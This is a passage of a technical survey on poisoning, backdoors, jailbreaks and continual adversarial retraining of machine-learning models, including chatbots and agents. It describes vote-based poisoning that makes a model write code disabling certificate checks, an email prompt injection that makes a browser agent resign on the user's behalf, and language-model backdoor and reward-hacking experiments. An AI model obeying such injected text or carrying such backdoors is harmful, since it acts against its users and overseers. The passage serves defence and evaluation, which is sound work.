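Chatbot users can often vote an answer up or down, and some companies use these votes in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user without special access could exploit this. Such a user controls the prompts and votes but cannot write the model's answers.

Hillel and colleagues' attacker tells the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The choice has to be uncertain because the attacker can't vote for a false answer the model never gives, and voting for one it always gives changes the model little. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, so the prompting step works on a much stronger model than the ones Hillel and colleagues trained.

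They trained mainly with a method named KTO, which uses single votes. For a prompt *x* and answer *y*, it minimises

$$1 - \sigma\left(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\right), \qquad r = \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \text{ given } x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \text{ given } x)}$$

Here *f* is 1 for a vote in favour and −1 for a vote against, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The ratio compares the answer's probability under the new model with its probability under the old one, $z_0$ measures how far the new model has moved overall, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training responds. Training on votes in favour makes an answer more likely.

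The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 pieces of feedback, of which 200 came from the attacker. Hillel and colleagues then asked questions without the instruction to choose at random:

- On multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model chose the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5%.
- On false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.
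- In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a check that a website is genuine, which lets an attacker intercept the data.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as with the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues studied. When 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still produced the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while votes on unrelated subjects do little to cancel them.

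The model repeated the false facts much less often outside multiple-choice tests. When Hillel and colleagues asked it directly about one of the invented animals or the financial news, it gave its original answers in tests with up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, even when 40% were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The insecure code is the more worrying result, because it appeared in ordinary use after only 200 poisoned examples. The model could already write insecure code, so training only had to make it more common.

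The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but the effect is much weaker.

### Poisoned preference data

An attacker who can write both answers in a comparison has more control. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied this using public preference datasets, which developers often download instead of paying people to compare answers. The attacker wants a model to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably.

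Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one preference dataset (1% of its size) and 2,000 to a smaller one (just under 5%). With the smaller dataset, the reward model scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally preferred in 87.8% of cases, compared with 22.2% without poison. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 71.8%, so a test of average accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

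The language model then learned the pattern from the reward model. In each round of training, it wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, a single round doubled how often the language model mentioned what the attacker had chosen. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack.

These percentages do not mean that preference data are harder to poison than votes, because the two attacks had different goals. The attacker who poisoned preference data added 2,000 to 3,500 pairs, far more than the 200 votes in Hillel's main experiments, but wanted the model to bring up a subject in answers to unrelated questions. Hillel's test questions were about the poisoned subject itself. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write training examples directly, 200 examples raised the rate of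 false multiple-choice answers to 97%, compared with 65% through votes.

### What real products add

Hillel and colleagues used a script to assemble the attacker's votes and trained on all of them. A company would probably filter its feedback first, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test commercial safeguards. Prompts that dictate the wording of an answer are easy to find, so an operator could exclude those conversations from training. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for less obvious prompts. Success rates in practice could therefore be higher or lower than those measured.

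Combining votes from many people helps most on popular subjects. If thousands of users vote on answers about a well-known company, 200 hostile votes may have little influence, but they could be the majority on an invented animal or an obscure software library, where hardly anyone else will vote. Limiting the number of votes per account forces the attacker to create more accounts. Combined votes can also produce bad results without an attacker. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and said a new training signal based on their votes may have contributed.

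The delay between a vote and the next release gives an operator time to find suspicious accounts and remove their votes, but it also gives a patient attacker time to collect more votes, as with the slow attacks on dated training data. Review before release works only if it covers the affected behaviour. In Hillel's tests, scores for general knowledge barely changed, so reviewers would have had to look specifically for insecure code.

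### Testing a system that learns from its users

An evaluator should measure the harm to people who are not attacking the system. If the attacker supplies a share *q* of the inputs, the harm is

$$\text{Harm}(q) = \text{Err}_{\text{others}}(q) - \text{Err}_{\text{others}}(0)$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{others}}$ is the error rate on the same set of other users' inputs each time. When *q* is 0, ordinary inputs should replace the attacker's, because batch size affects adaptation. The evaluator should also run a frozen copy on the same inputs to see whether adaptation is still worth having. In Su's tests, TENT reduced the error rate by 24.1 points in normal use, and the worst attack raised it by 54.1. If all errors cost the same and the model recovers at once, TENT is better than a frozen model as long as attacks are under way less than about 45% of the time.

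The attacker's share of each batch should range from a single input to the most that one person could plausibly send. Cong and colleagues found that poisoning 20% of inputs reduced TENT's accuracy by 2.9 points on undamaged photographs but by 11.6 on low-contrast ones, so each share needs testing on several kinds of data. For votes, the evaluator should vary the number of poisoned examples and their share separately, and compare each resulting model with one trained on the same ordinary votes without the poison. The test should include open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones.

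To measure recovery, the evaluator stops the attack, continues with clean data, and counts how many inputs the model needs before its accuracy is within, say, 1 percentage point of an unattacked copy's. Cong and colleagues gave 500 clean and 500 poisoned photographs to a model using DUA. Its accuracy on blurred photographs was 44.4% when the poisoned ones came last and 66.2% when the clean ones came last, so a test that ended with clean data would have missed most of the damage.

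Not every model recovers this way. Hoang and colleagues consider collapse permanent unless the operator resets the parameters, so the operator should keep a clean copy and the evaluator should measure how much accuracy the model loses after a reset. A chatbot test has to include at least one further round of training on clean votes, because the operator should not assume that those votes will remove the poison. When Hillel and colleagues mixed ordinary votes with poisoned ones, the ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack.

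## Retraining against new attacks without losing old protection

When an attack works on a deployed model, the most direct remedy is to train the model on that attack. The usual method is adversarial training, which follows the nested optimisation problem of Mądry and colleagues. For each batch of training examples, the trainer alters the examples to attack the current model, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the parameters have changed. With ten steps of projected gradient descent per example, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

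Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark that includes attacks absent from training, on which the best defence was 3.3% accurate under the worst attack. They argue that nobody can list every future attack, so researchers should also judge a defence by how quickly the operator can update it.

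### Attacks that become known one at a time

The 2024 paper names this goal continual adaptive robustness. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time *t*. The loss of a model *h* at that time is its average loss under the worst known attack on each input:

$$L(h,t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $P(x)$ is the input after attack *P*. The defender has a grace period $\Delta t$ after learning of a new attack, during which the loss may rise to $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$. At all other times the loss must stay below a stricter limit, $\delta_{\text{known}}$. Suppose an operator accepts errors on 60% of attacked inputs for a week after learning of a new attack and 45% otherwise. If the operator learns of an attack on day 10, the error rate must already be below 60% that day and must be below 45% by day 17. The model therefore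 needs some resistance to an attack before anyone has trained it on that attack.

This definition assumes that the defender learns how the attack works, for instance because a research group publishes it or the company's security team finds it. The defender can then generate attacked examples from clean, correctly labeled training data. In a harder version of the problem, which the 2024 paper calls adversarial resilience, the defender sees only the altered inputs that attackers send. Those inputs have no labels, and an attacker can use them to poison the next update.

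### Why training on a new attack weakens old protection

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how much protection a model loses when the defender learns of four attacks in sequence. The main experiment used CIFAR-10:

1. An $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the overall size of the change to a photograph.
2. StAdv, which moves pixels slightly to new positions.
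3. An $\ell_\infty$ attack, which changes each colour value by at most 8/255.
4. ReColor, which shifts colours across the photograph.

They trained a model on the first attack for 100 passes through the data and fine-tuned it for ten passes after each new attack. The first version classified 69.7% of photographs correctly under the $\ell_2$ attack. After fine-tuning on StAdv alone, that figure fell to 45.5%. Accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after fine-tuning on the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and to 3.9% after fine-tuning on ReColor.

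This is catastrophic forgetting, with attacks in place of tasks. Fine-tuning on StAdv reduces the loss on StAdv, and no term in that loss penalises changes that bring back the old weakness. But some of the drop in accuracy would have happened even without forgetting, because one network has to divide its capacity between two kinds of protection. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each photograph, accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack was 57.1%. By that measure, forgetting caused about half of the 24-point drop.

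A defender has an advantage over other continual learners because the defender knows how the old attack works and can generate new examples at any time, even if the old training files are gone.

### Limiting how far an attack can move the scores

Dai and colleagues looked for a way to make protection against one attack carry over to another. They proved a limit on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Let $h(x)$ be the list of scores that the model gives to the classes, and let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the furthest that each attack can move those scores from their values for the unmodified input *x*. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over a sample of *n* inputs,

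$$L_1(h) - L_2(h) \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and $M_2$ and changes by at most $M_1$ for each unit of distance between scores. The proof has three steps:

1. The average difference in loss over *n* inputs is probably close to the true difference, and the last term covers the error.
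2. For each input, the two losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the scores of its two attacked versions.
3. That distance is no greater than the sum of each version's distance from the unmodified input. If one attack moves the scores by 3 and the other by 1, the attacked versions are at most 4 apart.

The last term should be twice as large, because the difference between two such losses can range from $-M_2$ to $M_2$. This hardly affects the conclusion, since the corrected term is still below 0.03 with 10,000 inputs and $M_2 = 1$, for a bound that holds with 95% probability. A similar bound holds for distances between internal representations if the network's last layer is linear.

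The theorem suggests a method but does not guarantee that it will work, because it compares two attacks on one model rather than the same attack before and after an update. It also doesn't apply directly to robust accuracy, because a tiny change in the scores can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

To make the bound smaller, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\ell\big(h(P(x_i)),y_i\big) + \lambda\, d(x_i)\right]$$

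The first term is the usual loss on attacked examples. In the second, $d(x_i)$ is the furthest the attack in use can move the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Searching for the maximum is slow, so the method approximates it with a single step. It applies the penalty in the initial training and in each update, because reducing the distance for one attack lowers the bound whatever the other attack turns out to be.

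### Accuracy and cost after four attacks

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after the last update. "All four" is the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Training hours include the initial training and all three updates, except in the last row, where one model trained from scratch on all four attacks.

| Attacks used in each update | No attack | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | All four | Hours |
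|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack per photograph | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
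| From scratch, worst attack per photograph | 84.3% | 57.6% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 65.1% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Choosing one known attack per batch is a form of replay. The method picks attacks in proportion to the model's recent loss on them, so the model trains most often on the attacks that do the most damage. Replay mattered more than the penalty, because without replay the penalised model still lost most of its protection against StAdv. Adding the penalty to replay raised accuracy under all four attacks by 5.5 points.

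The plain method that trains on the worst known attack did slightly better on that measure in about the same total time. But each update is faster with the penalty. The last one took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 for the worst-attack method, which runs every known attack on every photograph and so slows down as attacks are added. The penalised model also made fewer mistakes on unmodified photographs. The total times are rough, since Dai and colleagues report both 17.2 and 11.2 hours for the same initial training.

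Most of the benefit came before any update. When trained with the penalty on only the $\ell_2$ attack, the first model classified 31.3% of photographs correctly under all four attacks, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. Three updates then added less than four percentage points.

The results were weaker in other experiments. With a different order of attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from $\ell_\infty$, the penalty added only one point to replay, and the worst-attack method was three points better than both. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the penalised method reached 42.6% under all four attacks, while training from scratch reached 55.3%. On CIFAR-100 the penalty generally did not help. Dai and colleagues also tried a penalty that needs less computation, which uses random noise instead of an attack. It improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks in initial training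 but often reduced protection in updates.

### Learning a jailbreak from one example

Chatbot operators often know less about a new attack than Dai's defender does. They may see a few conversations in which a jailbreak worked but not have the program or instructions that produced it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to defend against such an attack. They proposed that operators watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of trying to build a model that resists every jailbreak.

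The method generates many training examples from one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. The operator then fine-tunes a separate classifier on these prompts and on ordinary ones. The classifier screens prompts before they reach the chatbot. The chatbot doesn't change, so this kind of update cannot make it lose anything it has already learned.

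Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreak strategies on three chatbots, including GPT-4o. Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants. One variant used Morse code instead of the simpler codes used in training. Text-matching rules, another defence they tested, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants. Writing more prompts from each example helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

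The classifier refused few additional harmless prompts, but this result somewhat overstates its performance because its training included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The variants came from fixed test sets, so the experiment did not include an adaptive attack on the updated classifier. The chatbots are now old, but AI companies still use the same basic cycle of finding an attack, generating more like it and retraining.

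### A detector that labels its own training data

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, asked whether a jailbreak detector can keep up with new attacks without new human labels. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data to classify prompts as jailbreaks or benign. When they left this detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

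They then retrained it every week. The current detector labelled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced misses over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same rate as when retraining used correct labels for every prompt.

Self-labelling works when attacks change slowly, because each version of the detector only has to recognise attacks slightly different from those it was trained on. Suppose the detector flags anything that scores above 0.5. If a jailbreak scores 0.9, a slightly altered version might score 0.7 and still be correctly flagged. After the detector trains on that version as a jailbreak, a further alteration that would have scored 0.4 might score 0.7 too.

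The steps become too large if the first version is poor or retraining is rare. The table shows misses at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Own labels | Correct labels | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

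Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. The retrained detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the detector they never retrained. In the malware example, uncertain apps were the most useful to label because analysts supplied the correct answer. A detector that labels its own data is most likely to be wrong on the cases it is least certain about.

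Self-labelling also fails on attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text that makes a model comply. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. The rest would enter the next week's training data labelled as benign, so retraining could make the detector more confident that such prompts are benign.

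Piet and colleagues built a second system to find such attacks by testing what a prompt does. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system removes the harmful request from the prompt, inserts ten others on different subjects, and flags the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on the main dataset, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

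The dataset probably makes drift look slower than it is in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a public website, each combined with many harmful requests. The researchers used each template's votes to simulate how often people used it, which keeps popular old templates in circulation. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could submit a series of prompts that the detector narrowly fails to flag, so that it learns from its own errors, much as hostile users can steer a chatbot through votes.

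### Attack-and-retrain programmes at AI companies

AI companies now generate many of the attacks themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on indirect prompt injections, attacked Gemini 2.5 again with methods adapted to it, and tested the training combined with other defences. Google still treats indirect prompt injection as an open problem that needs continuing work, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

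OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Before finalising an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which returns the browser agent's full reasoning and actions in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Access to the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see it.

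In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned for the user instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The post doesn't give success rates for the old and new versions. OpenAI expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

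In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more general attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. According to IT Brief UK, GPT-Red compromised nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to GPT-5.5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 adversarially. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of such attacks, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

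These figures show that training on GPT-Red's attacks worked against GPT-Red, but they are less informative about attackers who use other methods. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several messages and at those hidden in images, so training on its output may do little to protect against either. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3, but the published figures do not show whether GPT-5.6 still resists every attack its predecessors had learned to resist.

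Outside testers can supply attacks that a company's own testing misses. The UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, including jailbreaks that worked against its monitoring regardless of the harmful request. OpenAI used the reports to improve the monitoring and to measure the result. Once used this way, the attacks are known and no longer show how the system copes with unfamiliar ones.

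### Testing every version against every attack

An operator can track old and new protection in a matrix with a row for each version of the model and a column for each attack, where each entry is that version's accuracy under that attack. Dai and colleagues' results for replay with the penalty form such a matrix. Italics mark attacks that a version had not yet trained on.

| Version | Newest attack in training | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | All four |
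|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\ell_2$ | 69.8% | *48.2%* | *34.0%* | *65.5%* | 31.3% |
| 1 | StAdv | 59.2% | 65.1% | *15.4%* | *63.3%* | 15.3% |
| 2 | $\ell_\infty$ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | *72.2%* | 35.5% |
| 3 | ReColor | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Ghiani and colleagues' measure of forgetting also works here, with attacks in place of batches of data. For StAdv and version 3, it is 65.1 − 58.5, or 6.6 percentage points. The largest loss in the matrix occurred when version 1 replaced version 0 and accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. The operator could not have measured this loss at the time because they had not yet discovered that attack. The update looked successful because the share of photographs classified correctly under both known attacks rose from at most 48.2% to 55.8%.

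The operator should therefore hold some attack families out of training and test every version on them. For a language model, it helps to report results separately for new examples of known jailbreaks, variants of them, and families the model has never trained on. These results can differ widely. Piet's detector caught 99.7% of slowly changing jailbreaks but only 14% of successful GCG prompts.

Each entry should come from a new attack adapted to that version's defences. Replaying prompts that fooled an earlier version is only a quick first check. The tester should also keep the result for every input to count robustness negative flips. Another column records errors on unmodified inputs or refusals of harmless requests. A final column records the time from discovering the newest attack to releasing the update, which the operator can compare with the grace period.

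Each new release adds a row to the matrix, and each new attack adds a column. The operator should fill in a new column for at least the current version and the one before it, to learn whether the last update created the weakness. Even if nothing had changed, about one in 20 columns would show a statistically significant change at the 95% level by chance, so the operator should confirm a surprising result on new inputs before blocking a release. If a held-out family of attacks starts to succeed, the operator will probably want to train on it, and will then have to find another family to hold out.

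## Which attacks and safeguards survive an update

Attacking every new version from scratch takes time and computing power, so an operator who retrains every day or week may want to rely on earlier test results. How safe this is depends on the attack. Retraining can make an evasion attack built against the old version fail, but it can also strengthen a backdoor or disable a safeguard.

### Evasion with outdated gradients

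An attacker who obtains a model's gradients needs time to turn them into an attack, and the operator may update the model in the meantime. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) measured how much this delay weakens the attack. They built three intrusion detectors and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far, with no adversarially altered traffic in the training data. The attacker took gradients on day *n* and used them to alter traffic on that day and the next two.

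The attack was feature-level, and the attacker had full knowledge of the day-*n* model. The table shows the results for projected gradient descent, and two related attacks gave similar results.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Day *n* | Day *n*+1 | Day *n*+2 | Malicious traffic missed, day *n* | Day *n*+1 | Day *n*+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
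| Neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

All three detectors were more than 90% accurate a day later, but accuracy is a poor measure of evasion here because elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, including the benign half. An intruder usually controls only the malicious traffic. On day *n* the convolutional network missed only 8% of the malicious traffic, and most of its lost accuracy came from false alarms on altered benign traffic. The plain neural network missed no malicious traffic before the attack, but it missed more than a tenth of it even when the attack used out-of-date gradients.

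The linear classifier's complete recovery is surprising. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an attack moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the old score, it lowers the score from the retrained model by

$$\epsilon \sum_i w_i^{\text{new}}\,\text{sign}(w_i^{\text{old}})$$

If most of the weights keep their signs, the attack should keep much of its effect. The training data for consecutive days overlapped, so the weights should be similar. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recovery to shifting weights but do not report how much the weights changed.

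The experiment covers only three days and two retrainings. Other researchers have found errors in the labels and features of its data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and elShehaby and Matrawy had to remove extreme values and convert thousands of numbers stored as text. An old attack would probably keep working longer against a detector that changes less at each update.

The experiment also leaves out attackers who refresh their knowledge. To include them, an evaluator can build attacks against version *s*, apply them to version *t*, and record

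$$S(s,t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_t(x_i+\delta_i^{\,s}) = \text{benign}\right]$$

for *m* malicious inputs. elShehaby and Matrawy measured *S*(*n*, *n*), *S*(*n*, *n*+1) and *S*(*n*, *n*+2). An attacker who obtains new gradients each day would achieve *S*(*n*+1, *n*+1), which they did not measure. Nothing in ordinary retraining teaches a detector to resist fresh attacks, so this rate could be as high as on day *n*.

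Daily retraining therefore helps only against attackers who take longer than a day to prepare. This gives limited support to Goodfellow's case for models that keep changing. McFadden and colleagues tested malware attackers who could respond to the current detector's decisions, and monthly updates barely hindered them. Any update can also cause robustness negative flips, in which the new model is fooled by attacks on inputs that the old model handled robustly.

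### Blind changes to network traffic

Some attackers change their traffic without knowing anything about the detector or seeing how it classifies the traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy consider these blind changes the most practical attack on intrusion detectors. They expect retraining to make little difference to such attacks, because the attacks do not depend on gradients.

Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested changes that an attacker makes without feedback from the detector, using real traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers. They padded malicious packets with 1 to 100 random bytes, which leaves the attack working, and compared the results with those for the unpadded originals. They tested 48 detectors, over eight days in one case study and four years in the other. Padding lowered the detection rate of detectors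 that drift had already weakened, but in some cases it made the malicious traffic easier to detect, and the attacker cannot tell which will happen.

An evaluator can reuse the same padded traffic on every version because the design of the traffic does not depend on the model. The evaluator still needs to measure the success rate on each version, for both padded and unpadded traffic, to separate the effect of padding from that of drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which follows Android malware detection over more than a decade, describes the interaction between the two effects as insufficiently characterised.

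### How quickly backdoors fade

A model that has learned a backdoor can forget it during later updates. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) define a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates for which its attack success rate stays above a threshold after the poisoning stops, and they set that threshold at 50%.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and on handwritten digits. They simulated drift by shifting the colours of the photographs or rotating the digits a further 4° before each update. Without updates, accuracy on the digits would have dropped from 99% to 46% after 15 rotations. The attacker usually poisoned 10% of the images, either in the original training set or in the first update. Every later update fine-tuned the model on new, clean images only.

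Backdoors with three kinds of trigger all faded, at different speeds:

- Backdoors from the original training set usually outlasted those from an update.
- More visible triggers, such as larger patches, lasted longer than subtle ones.
- Stronger drift made the model forget sooner.
- Poisoning several updates generally prolonged the backdoor, and an attacker who could poison enough of every update kept it intact.

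The effect of the amount of poison was less simple. For models whose loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere, Li and colleagues' proof gives the approximate number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring the parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of their clean values:

$$T \approx \frac{\alpha\, G}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the data, $G$ measures how strongly the poison pulls on a clean model, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the minimum curvatures of the loss on poisoned and clean data. If the curvatures are equal, doubling the poisoned share doubles the number of steps. Neural networks do not meet the proof's assumptions. In the experiments, adding more poison made the backdoor last longer up to a point, then made it last for fewer updates, eventually zero. A tester who tries only a large poisoned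 share could therefore miss the most durable backdoor.

Operators can speed up the forgetting of backdoors by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A constant rate of 0.5 cut backdoor survivability to zero but also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. Raising the rate gradually to 0.5 and then lowering it to zero was almost as effective against the backdoors and kept accuracy at 91%. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 5 to 20 helped much less.

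A survivability of zero means only that the attack success rate was no longer above 50% after one update, so the trigger might still work 40% of the time. Weakened backdoors are also harder to find. Li and colleagues tested two scanners, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which look for a small change that makes the model assign every image to one class. Both treat a score above 2 as evidence of a backdoor. They detected all three backdoors in the original CIFAR-10 models, but after one clean update, Neural Cleanse missed all three and TABOR found only one. Setting the scanners to accept weaker triggers caused some false alarms on clean models.

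These results apply to operators who fine-tune only on new data. In the malware pipeline that Chen and colleagues recommend, the model continues training on everything collected so far, so a poisoned app from January is still in the training data in December. Replaying old examples can also bring poison back. The operator then has to find and remove the poisoned examples, because waiting for the model to forget them will not work.

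### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples could not create alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show this most simply with handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. They fine-tuned a small classifier on these images and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when the patch was added.

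They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. The share rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never mistook unpatched images for a 7. In the original training data, either the patch or the shape of the digit could explain the label 7, but the clean images ruled out the shape. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the share fell to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the increase. On new images of 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the clean data. The clean data therefore extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

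Clarke and colleagues poisoned a language model with examples that looked harmless. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

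The researchers explain the result with a simple regression model. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. *q* ranges from 0, if the clean data are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it exactly. 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03 with the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

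The experiments mostly fit this pattern. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. Replacing half of the lists weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them even with 100,000 clean lists.

Adding clean data can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on the criteria for a task. When all the training examples showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the instruction present. When four fifths of the examples were clean, that rate rose to 15.7%.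 Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near the untrained model's level, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

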